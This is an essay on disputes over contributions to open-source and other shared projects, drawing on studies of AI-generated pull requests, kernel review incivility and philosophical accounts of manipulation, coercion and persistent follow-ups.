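# Legitimate persistence and manipulative pressure in disputes over contributions to open-source and other shared projects

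## How contribution disputes arise and what each side can fairly expect

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, copy, change and pass on. Much of it grows through changes proposed by outsiders, which the project's maintainers, the people with authority over its files, accept or refuse. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers. A contribution dispute is a disagreement over whether a project should accept someone's proposed change, review it, or explain why it refused. Wikis and other shared projects have such disputes too, but many software disputes happen in public threads, where researchers can read and count them.

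A contributor who gets no answer, or an unwelcome one, can write again, appeal to the project's own rules, or complain in public. Any of these can be legitimate advocacy, which tries to change the decision through honest reasons and open procedures and leaves the maintainer free to refuse. They can also be manipulative pressure, which relies on deceiving the maintainer or exploiting tiredness, guilt or fear. It is hard to tell which one a given message is without knowing what the contributor could fairly expect. Contributors can fairly expect something, though less than many of them think.

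### From proposal to decision

On GitHub, a large code-hosting site, contributors propose changes through pull requests. A contributor copies the project, edits the copy, and asks the maintainers to bring the edits into the original. Automated tests often run first. One or more maintainers then read the change, ask questions or request revisions, and either merge it (accept it) or close it (refuse it). They can also leave the request open and do nothing.

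Outsiders typically can't change the project directly, so they depend on the maintainers' decision, which is only partly technical. According to earlier research summarised in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026), maintainers ask whether a change suits the project's conventions and design, and acceptance also depends on the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and responsiveness during review.

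The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, handles contributions by email. A developer sends a patch (a set of changes) to a mailing list, and maintainers accept it, refuse it immediately or start a discussion. Accepted patches eventually reach Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, who has the final say on each official release. *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (Ferreira, Cheng and Adams, 2021) reports more than 1,000 emails a day on the main list and cites earlier work that found a rejection rate of about 66%. Acceptance rates on GitHub have been much higher. In a sample of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, which Raskin and colleagues use as their baseline, maintainers merged 84.73%. A contributor who brings expectations from one project to another is likely to misread a refusal.

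Most refusals cause no dispute. Ferreira and colleagues read 262 email threads about rejected kernel patches and found only 27 in which two parties disagreed and each gave reasons.

### What an open licence gives a contributor

An open licence settles little in these disputes. It lets anyone copy the code, modify it and distribute the result, on conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. A disappointed contributor can therefore fork the project, which means taking a copy and developing it separately. But the licence doesn't oblige anyone to read a pull request, merge it or explain a refusal. A project may promise more in its contribution guidelines or code of conduct.

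In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things people can do when they are unhappy with a firm or organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once and so gives complaints time to work. In open source, forking is exit, while follow-ups, appeals to rules and public criticism are voice. Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could credibly leave. A large company that threatens to fork a project may well be listened to. A newcomer's fork is no threat, because the users, the name and the release channels all stay with the original, and the newcomer has to maintain a whole project for one fix. So "you can always fork it" is a good answer to someone who claims a right to have their code merged, but a weak one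 to someone who says the project treated them badly.

### What maintainers are up against

Reviewing takes hours that nobody has set aside. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (March 2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three reports of security flaws a week. Some now receive hundreds at once, and he said a report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. At two hours each, a hundred reports would take one person five 40-hour weeks.

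For pull requests, the most direct count comes from Raskin and colleagues, who searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", a common insult for low-value machine-generated work. Because maintainers often retitle or tag requests they consider junk, the team searched titles and labels for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". The search returned 1,959 requests, and one researcher checked them by hand and removed 173 false matches, leaving 1,786. For each request still online, the team recorded who had closed it, whether the contributor had disclosed using AI, and what reason the maintainer or an automated bot had given.

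The earliest request dates from July 2024. Monthly requests stayed low until the autumn of 2025, rose to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and stayed near that level through July. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 requests, and the median time to refusal was about six hours. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of cases, and in 4.1% they protested the label or the closure.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any such request, and two of them, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python tool Click, accounted for about 42% of the requests. Raskin and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound, since other projects may handle unwanted submissions without using those words. The tiny merge rate is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code in general, because the sample includes only requests that maintainers had already condemned. Beginners who used no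 AI may have written some of them.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, avoid the labelling problem by counting all pull requests. They collected about 1.2 million from 294 widely used projects, fitted a statistical model to the 2023 and 2024 data, and compared its projection for 2025 with the actual number. Pull requests ran 6.8% above the projection. That is about 520 extra a week across all 294 projects, or fewer than two per project, but this average would not show whether some maintainers were overwhelmed. The share of requests merged fell by about 1% overall but by 18% among people who contributed to a project only once.

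The study has no comparison group, so its estimates include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. The drop for one-time contributors could mean that newcomers' submissions got worse or that reviewers lost patience with strangers, and the difference matters for disputes.

In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a project maintainer, describes three pull requests from someone with no known history in his project. Each corrected spelling and grammar in code comments, with fixes made by the AI model Claude. He calls the changes "harmless and correct", but he decided that they weren't really about the project and closed all three without comment, which he concedes may have been unreasonable. His guess about the contributor's motive could easily be right, but he didn't ask the contributor before closing the requests.

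### What contributors run into

Contributors often get no reply. Of the 15,915 kernel threads that contained a patch and that Ferreira and colleagues classed as rejected, 3,446, or more than a fifth, had no reply from anyone. The study wasn't designed to measure silence, and the true share for refused patches is uncertain. Its method wrongly classed some accepted patches as rejected (110 of the 372 threads sampled and checked), and a maintainer may have merged some of the unanswered ones without saying so.

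Other contributors have their requests closed without a reason. Raskin and colleagues' tally counts 439 of 1,779 slop-labelled requests, about a quarter, as unexplained, although they write that most were. Transformers and Click account for 339 of those, and in the remaining 74 projects the share is closer to one in ten. Another 117 contributors were told that their request looked AI-generated, which is hard to act on.

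Ferreira and colleagues studied rudeness in 1,545 emails from 262 kernel threads, dated January 2018 to March 2019. They coded the tone of each sentence and called an email uncivil if it contained at least one instance of bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name calling, threat or vulgarity. They found 112 uncivil emails, 56 civil ones, and 1,377 that were purely technical and had no discernible tone. Their headline figure, that two thirds of "non-technical" emails were uncivil, is based on only the 168 civil and uncivil emails. Uncivil emails made up 7.25% of the total.

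Maintainers wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil emails and developers wrote 26, but individually the uncivil maintainers were not significantly more uncivil than the developers. Maintainers most often reacted to a solution they thought inappropriate, a breach of the community's conventions or poor code. Developers reacted to the feedback itself, to the conventions and to misunderstandings, and some complained about quick or unexplained rejections. "I find it very surprising that you rejected 146 useful update suggestions so easily," one wrote to a maintainer. After an uncivil email from a maintainer, the most common outcome was that the developer stopped replying or dropped the patch (24 cases). Developers retaliated in ten cases, and in three somebody objected to the tone.

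These percentages come from one community, notorious for its bluntness, in a period that included Torvalds' temporary break from his role and the adoption of a code of conduct, so they shouldn't be generalized to other projects. The pattern of people quietly leaving is more worrying, since a project that looks only at open quarrels won't notice it.

### Why toxicity classifiers say little about polite pressure

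Toxicity classifiers are programs that look for signs of rudeness in a message's wording and label the message as toxic or not. In *Did You Miss My Comment or What?*, Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022) give the widely used definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran a classifier on comments from 2,828 GitHub projects and found that profanity was the most common kind of toxicity, followed by trolling and insults.

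Suppose a contributor writes to an exhausted volunteer maintainer every other day: "No rush at all! I just feel bad for everyone still losing data while this waits." The wording is polite. If users really are losing data, one such message is a fair reminder. If the contributor made that up, it is a lie meant to produce guilt. Judging the message requires knowing whether the claim is true, how many messages came before, and whether the maintainer has already answered, and a program that scores only the wording doesn't have that information.

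Toxicity labels miss even some impolite pressure. Miller and colleagues found that entitled and demanding comments were among the most common forms of toxicity in 100 toxic GitHub threads, but in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025), 26 of 74 comments that showed entitlement did not count as toxic. Sentiment tools, which sort text into positive, negative and neutral, do worse. One that Ferreira and colleagues tested on their kernel sentences missed 91% of the negative ones, a class that included all the uncivil ones.

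Newer tools read whole conversations. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) describes one that forecasts when a GitHub thread will turn toxic, with a high F1 score of 0.901 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But the tool still forecasts only toxic comments, and a long campaign of polite guilt-tripping may never produce one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, labelled 4,000 film dialogues for manipulation and found that training language models on existing toxicity and mental-health data did not help them recognise it. While building the collection, the researchers also had GPT-4 pick out manipulative dialogues, and they agreed with 464 of the 1,378 picks they checked. On the same collection, *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports F1 scores no higher than 0.16 for naming techniques such as denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalization. Film dialogue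 differs greatly from code review, and current models may well do better than these. But toxicity and manipulation are different things, so even a perfect toxicity detector would flag a contributor who swears while making a fair point.

### What is fair, and the case of Ana

Maintainers can fairly expect contributors to read the project's guidelines, understand the change they are submitting, and accept a rejection, at least once they have been given a reason. Maintainers don't owe every stranger a full review, and at the current volume of submissions some couldn't provide one. In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 71% said they would be likely to close submissions with obvious red flags, such as drastic rewrites, without reviewing them. That seems defensible if the project states the rule in advance.

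Contributors can expect honesty and, where a project invites contributions, some kind of answer. Ferreira and colleagues recommend that maintainers always say why they rejected a patch. Writing a sentence takes little time compared with the hours a contributor may have spent, and without it the contributor can't tell whether the patch has a fixable flaw or would never be accepted. Another reason to answer is that "if you ignore people they get more mad," as one interviewee observed in *Nip it in the Bud* (2023), a study of moderation in open-source projects.

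The objection is that maintainers have to write the sentence again for every submission, that reasons invite rebuttals, and that a contributor using AI may have spent a minute on the work rather than hours. This is persuasive for typo fixes from a chatbot, but much less so when a person has found a bug, fixed it and tested the fix. Maintainers often can't tell at a glance which kind of submission they have received.

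In an invented case, Ana discovers that a small open-source library she uses corrupts certain dates. She writes a fix, adds a test and opens a pull request, her first in this project. Nobody replies for five weeks. Then a maintainer closes it with the words "not a good fit". A month later the same maintainer merges a similar patch from a regular contributor.

The licence lets Ana fork the project, but that would fix the dates for her and hardly anyone else. She can fairly expect a real reason for the rejection, and "not a good fit" barely counts as one. Whether she can fairly complain that the later patch was merged depends on things she can't see. That patch might be smaller, cover a case hers missed, or come from someone who will still be around when it breaks. The maintainer might have changed their mind, or might trust people they know and not look closely at anyone else's work. In that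 last case, Ana is right to be annoyed. The maintainer knows almost nothing about Ana and may have closed a dozen chatbot-written patches that week. It seems reasonable for her to write back and ask what made the later patch a better fit.

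## What makes pressure manipulative

Ana's question about the later patch is fair, but the maintainer may never answer it. She could then write several very different things.

- Persuasion gives the maintainer reasons and leaves the choice with them. Ana might write, "The patch you merged still turns 29 February into 1 March, and the attached test shows it."
- Manipulation tries to get the result by other means, short of force. "I nearly gave up programming when you closed this, but I told myself you'd do the right thing" would be manipulative if Ana had never thought of giving up programming.
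- Coercion threatens to make refusal costly: "Merge this by Friday or I'll fill your issue tracker with junk until you do."
- Harassment is repeated contact that is hostile or that the other person has asked to stop. "You're still a pathetic excuse for a maintainer" would qualify if it were Ana's ninth email to the maintainer's private address.

Harassment needn't be an attempt to change anything. By the ninth email, Ana may have given up on the patch and just want to hurt someone. Persuasion, manipulation and coercion are all ways of influencing a decision, and manipulation is the hardest to define. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) begins with ten tactics that a man named Irving might try on a woman named Tonya after his reasons fail to persuade her. For instance, he could exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag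 her, or make it clear that he'll sulk if she doesn't give in. People call all of these manipulation, although exaggerating and sulking don't obviously have much in common.

### Five accounts of manipulation

None of Irving's ten tactics completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation, although one common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. When he makes her feel guilty, she still deliberates, with guilt as one of the things on her mind. The reasoning behind the common idea is that manipulation is supposed to be the opposite of rational persuasion, which works through a person's ability to deliberate, so manipulation must go around that ability. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked the way people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't.

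Broadening the definition of manipulation to cover every non-rational influence would include guilt trips, but also graphic warnings about texting while driving and dressing up for a job interview. It would also include an open-source contributor posting a user's furious account of missing a hospital appointment because of a date bug, an appeal to feeling that the maintainer ought to see. A defender of the definition could say that some emotional appeals count as rational, but would then have to explain which ones, and that is more or less the question the definition was meant to answer.

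Other philosophers still define manipulation by its relation to reason, but don't require it to bypass reason. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo describes it as interfering with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Both descriptions fit guilt trips better than the idea of bypassing reason does, but somebody still has to say which reasons count. A maintainer's reasons for refusing a patch may include both the project's design and their wish for a free weekend.

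In an early account from 1996, Noggle treated manipulation as a kind of trickery. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. This explains why lying and guilt-tripping both count as manipulation, since the liar produces a false belief and the guilt-tripper produces guilt that the situation doesn't call for. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless jealousy, fits the account closely.

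Nagging doesn't fit well with the view that manipulation works by causing false beliefs or misplaced emotions. A maintainer who gets daily messages about a patch may have neither, and may merge it just to stop the messages.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standard decides when an emotion is out of place. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own standard, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) classes it as influencer-centred. *(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk 2022) discusses a case by Anne Barnhill that challenges this account. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely believes that she ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standard he isn't trying to produce a faulty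 emotion. Yet what he does looks like a textbook guilt trip. A contributor who has lost data to a bug may likewise sincerely believe that a volunteer who hasn't fixed it should feel terrible.

If manipulation is a form of pressure, it is easier to see why nagging can be manipulative. This view places manipulation between persuasion, which exerts no force, and coercion, which exerts the most. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, and could refuse, but finds it awkward and takes the drug to stay on good terms. Maintainers who merge a patch because they can't face another message from its author are in much the same position.

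But plenty of pressure isn't manipulative. "We release on Monday, and if the fix isn't in by then we'll have to ship without your library" puts a maintainer under pressure but also gives them useful information. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, a blog post on the philosophy of influence, makes the general point that the grey area between persuasion and coercion is large and contains much that isn't manipulation. Joel Rudinow (1978) had already proposed a narrower account, in which pressure is manipulative only when it plays on some supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. On his account, it matters whether Ana writes on Monday because of a release, or because the maintainer has just posted about being burnt out and she expects them to give in. The pressure account also doesn't cover a quiet, successful lie, which puts no pressure on anyone.

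*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decision covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On this view, the target of manipulation is never aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open, and a threat works only if the target notices it. The view is appealing because people can't weigh, discount or resist an influence they can't see. It handles invented supporters very well, because a maintainer who thinks five users want a feature can't allow for the fact that four of them are the same person.

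Janice is a counterexample, since she could know what her father was doing and cancel anyway. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden successfully, it stops being manipulation whenever the target sees through it. If an alert maintainer and a sleepy one received the same message, it would be manipulative only for the sleepy one, even though the answer should depend on the sender's conduct and not the recipient's alertness. Klenk also worries that this view suggests the wrong remedy, which is to train the targets instead of restraining the manipulators.

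A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that open guilt trips aren't manipulation. Either Janice couldn't resist and her father coerced her, or she could have resisted and the decision was hers, though she made it for a bad reason. This reply is consistent but doesn't help much in a contribution dispute. A maintainer who recognises a guilt trip and still feels its pull has a legitimate complaint, and it seems strange to tell them they were merely persuaded by a bad reason.

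Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator picks a method of getting someone to do something without caring whether it will show them any reasons they have for doing it. A rough test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. Mike would probably have kept talking about his fear whether or not it told Janice anything about New York. In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the earlier word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are cunning and take great care.

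Klenk's account is about whether the chosen method helps the target see good reasons, not whether the target has them. Even if Ana's patch were excellent and the maintainer had good reason to merge it, she would be manipulating the maintainer if she chose her words only for their effect and didn't care whether they showed why the patch was good.

The difficulty with Klenk's account is that it covers so much. He accepts that it includes many ordinary sales, some of what parents do with small children, and perhaps coercion, and he replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. In open source, it might also include commenting "bump" to push a pull request back to the top of the maintainer's notifications, since nobody chooses that comment to show the maintainer a reason to review the request. One such comment is harmless, and calling it manipulative would make the word nearly useless as a criticism.

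None of these accounts covers every case well. Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure in his Mistake Account (2025). On this account, trickery leads people to make a mistake about the world, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, which is another kind of mistake. But a maintainer who merges a harmless typo fix to end an argument may not be making a mistake, because merging it could be the best available use of their evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article concedes that the claim about acting against one's better judgement may not convince everyone.

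Another option is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure and accept that the two may have nothing deeper in common. One such definition of manipulative pressure is deceiving a maintainer or exploiting tiredness, guilt or fear. Philosophers dislike these definitions because they don't explain what makes both kinds of influence manipulative. That seems a minor drawback when judging messages. Barnhill (2022) has argued that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether it is really objectionable.

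### "I will fork the project if you refuse"

Threats are better understood than guilt trips, largely because of Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Suppose a contributor wants to stop a maintainer from refusing a patch, and says they will bring about some consequence if the maintainer refuses. The contributor coerces the maintainer if that consequence would make refusing less attractive than accepting, the maintainer believes the contributor, and the maintainer accepts at least partly to avoid the consequence.

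These conditions alone don't separate threats from offers. A robber says he'll hurt you unless you hand over your wallet, and a travel agent says you'll get no holiday unless you pay. Both make an outcome depend on what you do. To tell them apart, Nozick compares the proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. The robber has made a threat, because people don't normally get hurt for keeping their wallets, and the travel agent has made an offer, because people don't normally get free holidays. "Merge this and I'll maintain the date code for a year" is also an offer, because a maintainer who refuses it is no worse off than before.

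If Ana tells the maintainer that the next version of the programming language will break their date code, she is giving a warning rather than a threat. The broken code would be a bad consequence of refusing her fix, but she wouldn't cause it. People can also warn others about things they will do themselves. For Nozick, part of what makes something a threat is that the speaker chooses the consequence at least partly because it makes refusal worse. Someone giving a warning would do the same thing even if it didn't make refusal worse.

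Suppose Ana writes, "I will fork the project if you refuse." If her company's invoices need correct dates and she would make her own copy even if the maintainer never read the message, she is giving a warning, and a considerate one, because the maintainer learns what refusal will lead to. If she has no use for a fork and mentions it only because she thinks the maintainer dreads a split, the same sentence is at least an attempt at a threat.

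Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline, and "normal or expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick gives the example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day offers to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

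After a routine refusal, nothing usually happens, so a fork leaves the maintainer worse off than expected. But the licence permits forks, so the maintainer has no right that others refrain from forking. Nozick's rule uses the baseline the recipient prefers, which for the maintainer is presumably the one with no fork, so Ana's empty-handed announcement would count as a threat.

That seems too harsh. The ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises a similar objection that Harry Frankfurt raised to Nozick, using the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were and than they expected to be, but he has made them a poorer offer, not a threat. A company is rather like that merchant if it has been lending a project two engineers and says it will move them to its own fork if the project won't take its changes. The project may suffer badly, but the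 company never owed it the engineers.

Alan Wertheimer's two-part test, from his book *Coercion* (1987), gives more plausible results. A proposal is coercive if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights, and would give them no reasonable choice but to give in. Ana's fork meets neither condition. The maintainer has no right to be free of forks and can reasonably let a newcomer fork, since hardly anyone will follow her. The company's plan meets the second condition if the project can't survive without the engineers, but it doesn't meet the first. It would meet both if the company had promised the engineers until the end of the year and used the promise as leverage in November.

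Announcing a fork is usually a warning, or at worst hard bargaining. It is manipulative when it is a bluff, and it can become coercive when the contributor also threatens something the licence doesn't allow, such as releasing the fork under the project's own name to confuse its users. Having a right to do something doesn't always make it fair to threaten it, as blackmail shows, but announcing a fork that the contributor really intends to use is unlikely to be blackmail.

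Nozick counts something as coercion only if it works. By his definition, a maintainer who laughs at the threat "I'll fill your issue tracker with junk" has not been coerced. Other philosophers, including Grant Lamond, separate coercion from coerciveness, so that a failed threat can still be coercive. Klenk likewise separates acting manipulatively from succeeding in manipulating someone. People judging messages in a contribution dispute need definitions that don't depend on success, because otherwise a message would not count as coercive or manipulative if the maintainer resisted it.

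### A just grievance and a fair tactic

Wrongful pressure and manipulation overlap but are not the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia article on manipulation gives an example against Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulativeness is the vice of trying too hard to influence other people. In the example, someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for themselves and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome. This is too much influence, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation.

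Ana could easily become this person. Suppose the maintainer politely tells her the decision is final, and she keeps posting the same correct argument about 29 February every few days, under her own name and without exaggerating. She is wrong to take up the maintainer's time after a clear answer. But she isn't deceiving anyone, and she may expect the argument to succeed once the maintainer reads it properly. If she stops caring about the argument and relies on the maintainer getting tired, the same messages become manipulative on any account that treats pressure as a form of manipulation. Defenders of the hidden-influence view would disagree as long as she did it openly, but the maintainer can ask her to stop whether or not the messages are manipulative.

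The opposite combination, a just grievance pursued manipulatively, is at least as common in ordinary life. Suppose the maintainer really did favour the regular contributor and never looked at Ana's code. Ana then has good grounds for complaint. If she invents a hospital that is losing patient records, she has lied to frighten someone, but her original complaint is still justified. A maintainer who discovers the lie may understandably be tempted to dismiss the whole complaint, but that would be a mistake.

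Some philosophers have more sympathy for manipulation by people with little power. Patricia Greenspan notes an argument that people in subordinate positions may resort to it because they can't act openly to get what they want, and Len Bowers has described manipulation by prisoners as a low-key way of fighting back. A newcomer facing a silent maintainer has a little in common with people in these positions. But the argument applies only when people have no honest way to act, and Ana has several, though they may all fail. She can ask again, propose her test separately, tell other users about the bug or keep her own copy.

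Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every circumstance. The usual test case is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many would say there is always something wrong with manipulating a person, but that other considerations can outweigh it, and that one should still prefer an honest method if one is available. It is hard to think of a pull request that would justify manipulation on those terms. Even if a maintainer were ignoring a flaw that endangered people's lives, a true description of the flaw would probably do more good than a false one.

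Maintainers also have power over contributors and can manipulate them. A maintainer who has already decided to reject a patch, but writes "we're very keen on this, just a few more changes" to get free work on the tests, has manipulated its author about as clearly as anyone in these examples.

### Five questions about a message

No single account settles every case, so it helps to take from each the feature it explains best. This gives readers of a thread five questions to ask.

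1. Are the claims and identities true? This comes from the trickery account, on which a false belief is the plainest way to spoil someone's decision, and from the hidden-influence account, because a maintainer can't allow for an interest that the contributor has concealed. It covers the number of affected users, the severity of a bug, and who is speaking. Being wrong isn't the same as lying, so a false claim is a reason to check and perhaps to correct the contributor before accusing them of anything.

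2. Does the message give a reason that bears on the decision? Klenk's account supports this most directly, with help from Gorin's idea of failing to track reasons. Feelings can be relevant. A user's distress at losing data bears on how urgent a fix is. "I spent three weekends on this" has no bearing on whether the code is good, although it does have some bearing on whether the contributor deserves an explanation, so it matters which decision the message is about.

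3. Does it attach a penalty to refusal? The pressure account and the work on coercion lie behind this question. The penalty may be emotional, as when someone makes it known that they will be crushed. A consequence that would follow anyway is a warning, and withdrawing a favour that nobody promised is usually just a worse offer. Wertheimer's test helps with the rest: would the penalty leave the maintainer worse off than they ought to be, and could they reasonably refuse and put up with it?

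4. Does it respond to answers already given? People who are trying to show someone a reason have to take an interest in why it didn't convince them the first time. Ignoring the answer suggests indifference in Klenk's sense. It can also be the fault of the persistent arguer, who is sincere but won't let the other person decide. The question has less force when the maintainer has said nothing, or only "not a good fit", because there is so little to respond to.

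5. Is the burden proportionate? Baron's idea of trying too hard to influence people supports this one, and so does a point by Michael Cholbi, who suggested that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their values. A long message about a bug that destroys data may be worth a maintainer's hour. The same message about a comma isn't. A disproportionate burden can be unfair even where nobody is manipulating anybody.

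Some of these answers matter more than others. A deliberate lie about something that matters to the decision is enough to make a message manipulative, and a threat that meets Wertheimer's test is enough to make it coercive. The lack of a reason is very little evidence of manipulation, since a harmless message like "any news?" doesn't give one either. Ignored answers and heavy burdens are stronger evidence as they accumulate, but they may show only that someone is being a nuisance.

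Suppose that Ana writes: "You said this wasn't a good fit, but the patch you merged fails on the same date. I've attached a test. Could you tell me what I'm missing? I'm keeping a fork for work either way." Her message is slightly prickly but fair. The test bears on the decision, responds to the only answer she has had, and lets the maintainer check her claim in a few minutes. By saying "either way", she makes clear that the fork isn't a penalty for refusing.

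She could instead write: "My whole team is shocked that you'd choose a friend's code over mine. I just hope nobody loses anything important." If she works alone, the first sentence contains a lie. Even if she has a team and they are shocked, their shock isn't evidence about the code. The second sentence hints at a disaster without describing a problem the maintainer could investigate. The accusation of favouritism might be true, and it deserves an answer. The rest seems designed to make the maintainer feel watched and guilty.

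### Intent, and how little of it observers can see

Most of these accounts depend partly on the sender's intent, but people reading the thread can see only the messages. Intent separates a lie from an honest mistake, a threat from a warning, and sincerely repeating an argument from repeating it until the maintainer tires.

Manipulation may not need a fully formed plan, however. Baron argues that it is enough to try to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it, even if you don't realize you are doing this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and as Manne describes the case, that is plausibly their purpose, although Joan would sincerely deny it. Some philosophers would say that Joan isn't manipulating anyone. If Manne is right, a contributor's honest "I didn't mean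 to pressure you" doesn't settle whether they were manipulative, and neither does a maintainer's certainty that they meant to.

*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, another philosophy blog post, focuses on influence that isn't accidental. This category is broader than intended influence, and using it postpones the question of whether an AI agent has intentions. For human contributors, too, behaviour over time is often the best available evidence. Someone who says that a bug affects thousands of users may have misread a download count, but a mistake becomes much less likely if they repeat the figure the day after the maintainer explains the error. Someone who announces a fork and quietly starts one was probably giving a warning, but someone who never starts one may also have sincerely meant to and run out of time.

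Intent matters most when people decide how much to blame someone or whether to ban them, and less when a maintainer only has to decide how to reply. If a maintainer writes "You haven't said which users are affected", they can check that this is true, and the contributor can fix it. "You're trying to manipulate me" is a claim about another person's mind, and a maintainer usually has little evidence for it in a first exchange with a stranger.

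## When repeated follow-ups stop being reasonable

By a contributor's fifth message, a maintainer knows rather more about them than in a first exchange, even if the words haven't changed. "Any news?" is harmless after a month of silence and infuriating if the same person also sent it yesterday and the day before. Whether persistence is reasonable depends mostly on four things, which a reader can check without guessing at anybody's motives:

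- the interval since the last message
- the number of follow-ups so far
- whether the latest one has new content, such as a test, a smaller patch or a better description of the bug
- whether the maintainer has already given an answer

Whether the request has been answered and whether a follow-up adds anything new usually matter more than the number of messages or days, which people tend to count. A contributor who sends six messages in six months without ever getting a reply has probably done nothing wrong. It is probably wrong to send three messages in the week after a clear refusal if they add nothing new.

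### Silence and refusal

A maintainer who hasn't replied may have missed the pull request, forgotten it, fallen ill, or decided against it and put off saying so. The contributor can't tell which, but a reminder helps in nearly all of these cases. It also doesn't ask the maintainer to reconsider, because the maintainer hasn't announced a decision. In the Linux Foundation's *role of a linux kernel maintainer*, one maintainer invites such reminders after a few weeks. He would much rather reply that he hasn't got to a patch yet than lose patches and make people angry.

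Once a maintainer has considered a patch and explained why they refused it, it is hard to see how sending the same request again could properly succeed. If the maintainer misread the patch, the contributor can point out the mistake, which would add something new to the request. Otherwise, repeating the request can work only if the maintainer gets tired or embarrassed. Many contributors aren't counting on that and just hope to catch the maintainer in a better mood, which is understandable but a poor reason to keep asking.

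Contributors can still discuss a change after a reviewer refuses it. *Followthrough*, a chapter of the Linux kernel's guide for new developers, says they needn't accept every change reviewers request. They can explain what a reviewer has misunderstood or defend their solution on technical grounds. If that persuades no one, and especially if others start to agree with the reviewer, they should think again. Contributors who repost code without responding to earlier comments are likely to get nowhere. As a last resort, they can appeal to a more senior developer. That developer may also disagree, but the appeal at least avoids pressing the same tired reviewer again.

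Wikipedia's page on disruptive editing covers people who refuse to "get the point" and keep pressing a view long after everyone else has decided to move on. They can be disruptive even if their point is valid, and others may have heard their idea before rejecting it. The Wikipedia essay *Don't bludgeon the process* describes people who try to win a discussion by the volume of their comments, typically by replying to almost everyone who disagrees with them. Those replies can be excessive even if each one contains a new argument.

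Wikipedia's advice on accepting rejection assumes that a group has discussed the question and reached some agreement. Ana was told only "not a good fit", without any discussion, so she can reasonably suspect that nobody heard her and ask for a reason. For cases where nobody replies at all, Wikipedia's page on responding to a failure to discuss gives the example of an editor who requests a discussion, waits, sends a reminder, waits again and finally asks for help at a public noticeboard. Editors who do this should expect others to examine their conduct too.

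### How often contributors may ask

Several large software projects have written rules on reminders. The Linux kernel has a general guide to submitting patches, which Brown (2023) revised in *docs* to give reviewers more time. The kernel's networking developers have their own rules in *Networking subsystem (netdev)*. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has a code-review policy, and the Python programming language has a guide for contributors, *Lifecycle of a pull request*.

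| Guide | When to send a reminder | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| General kernel guide, as revised by Brown | After at least a week, or longer in busy periods | A ping, or after a couple of weeks the patch again, marked "RESEND" |
| Linux kernel networking rules | After more than a week of silence, if the patch is no longer on the active list | A question about the next step, or a new version |
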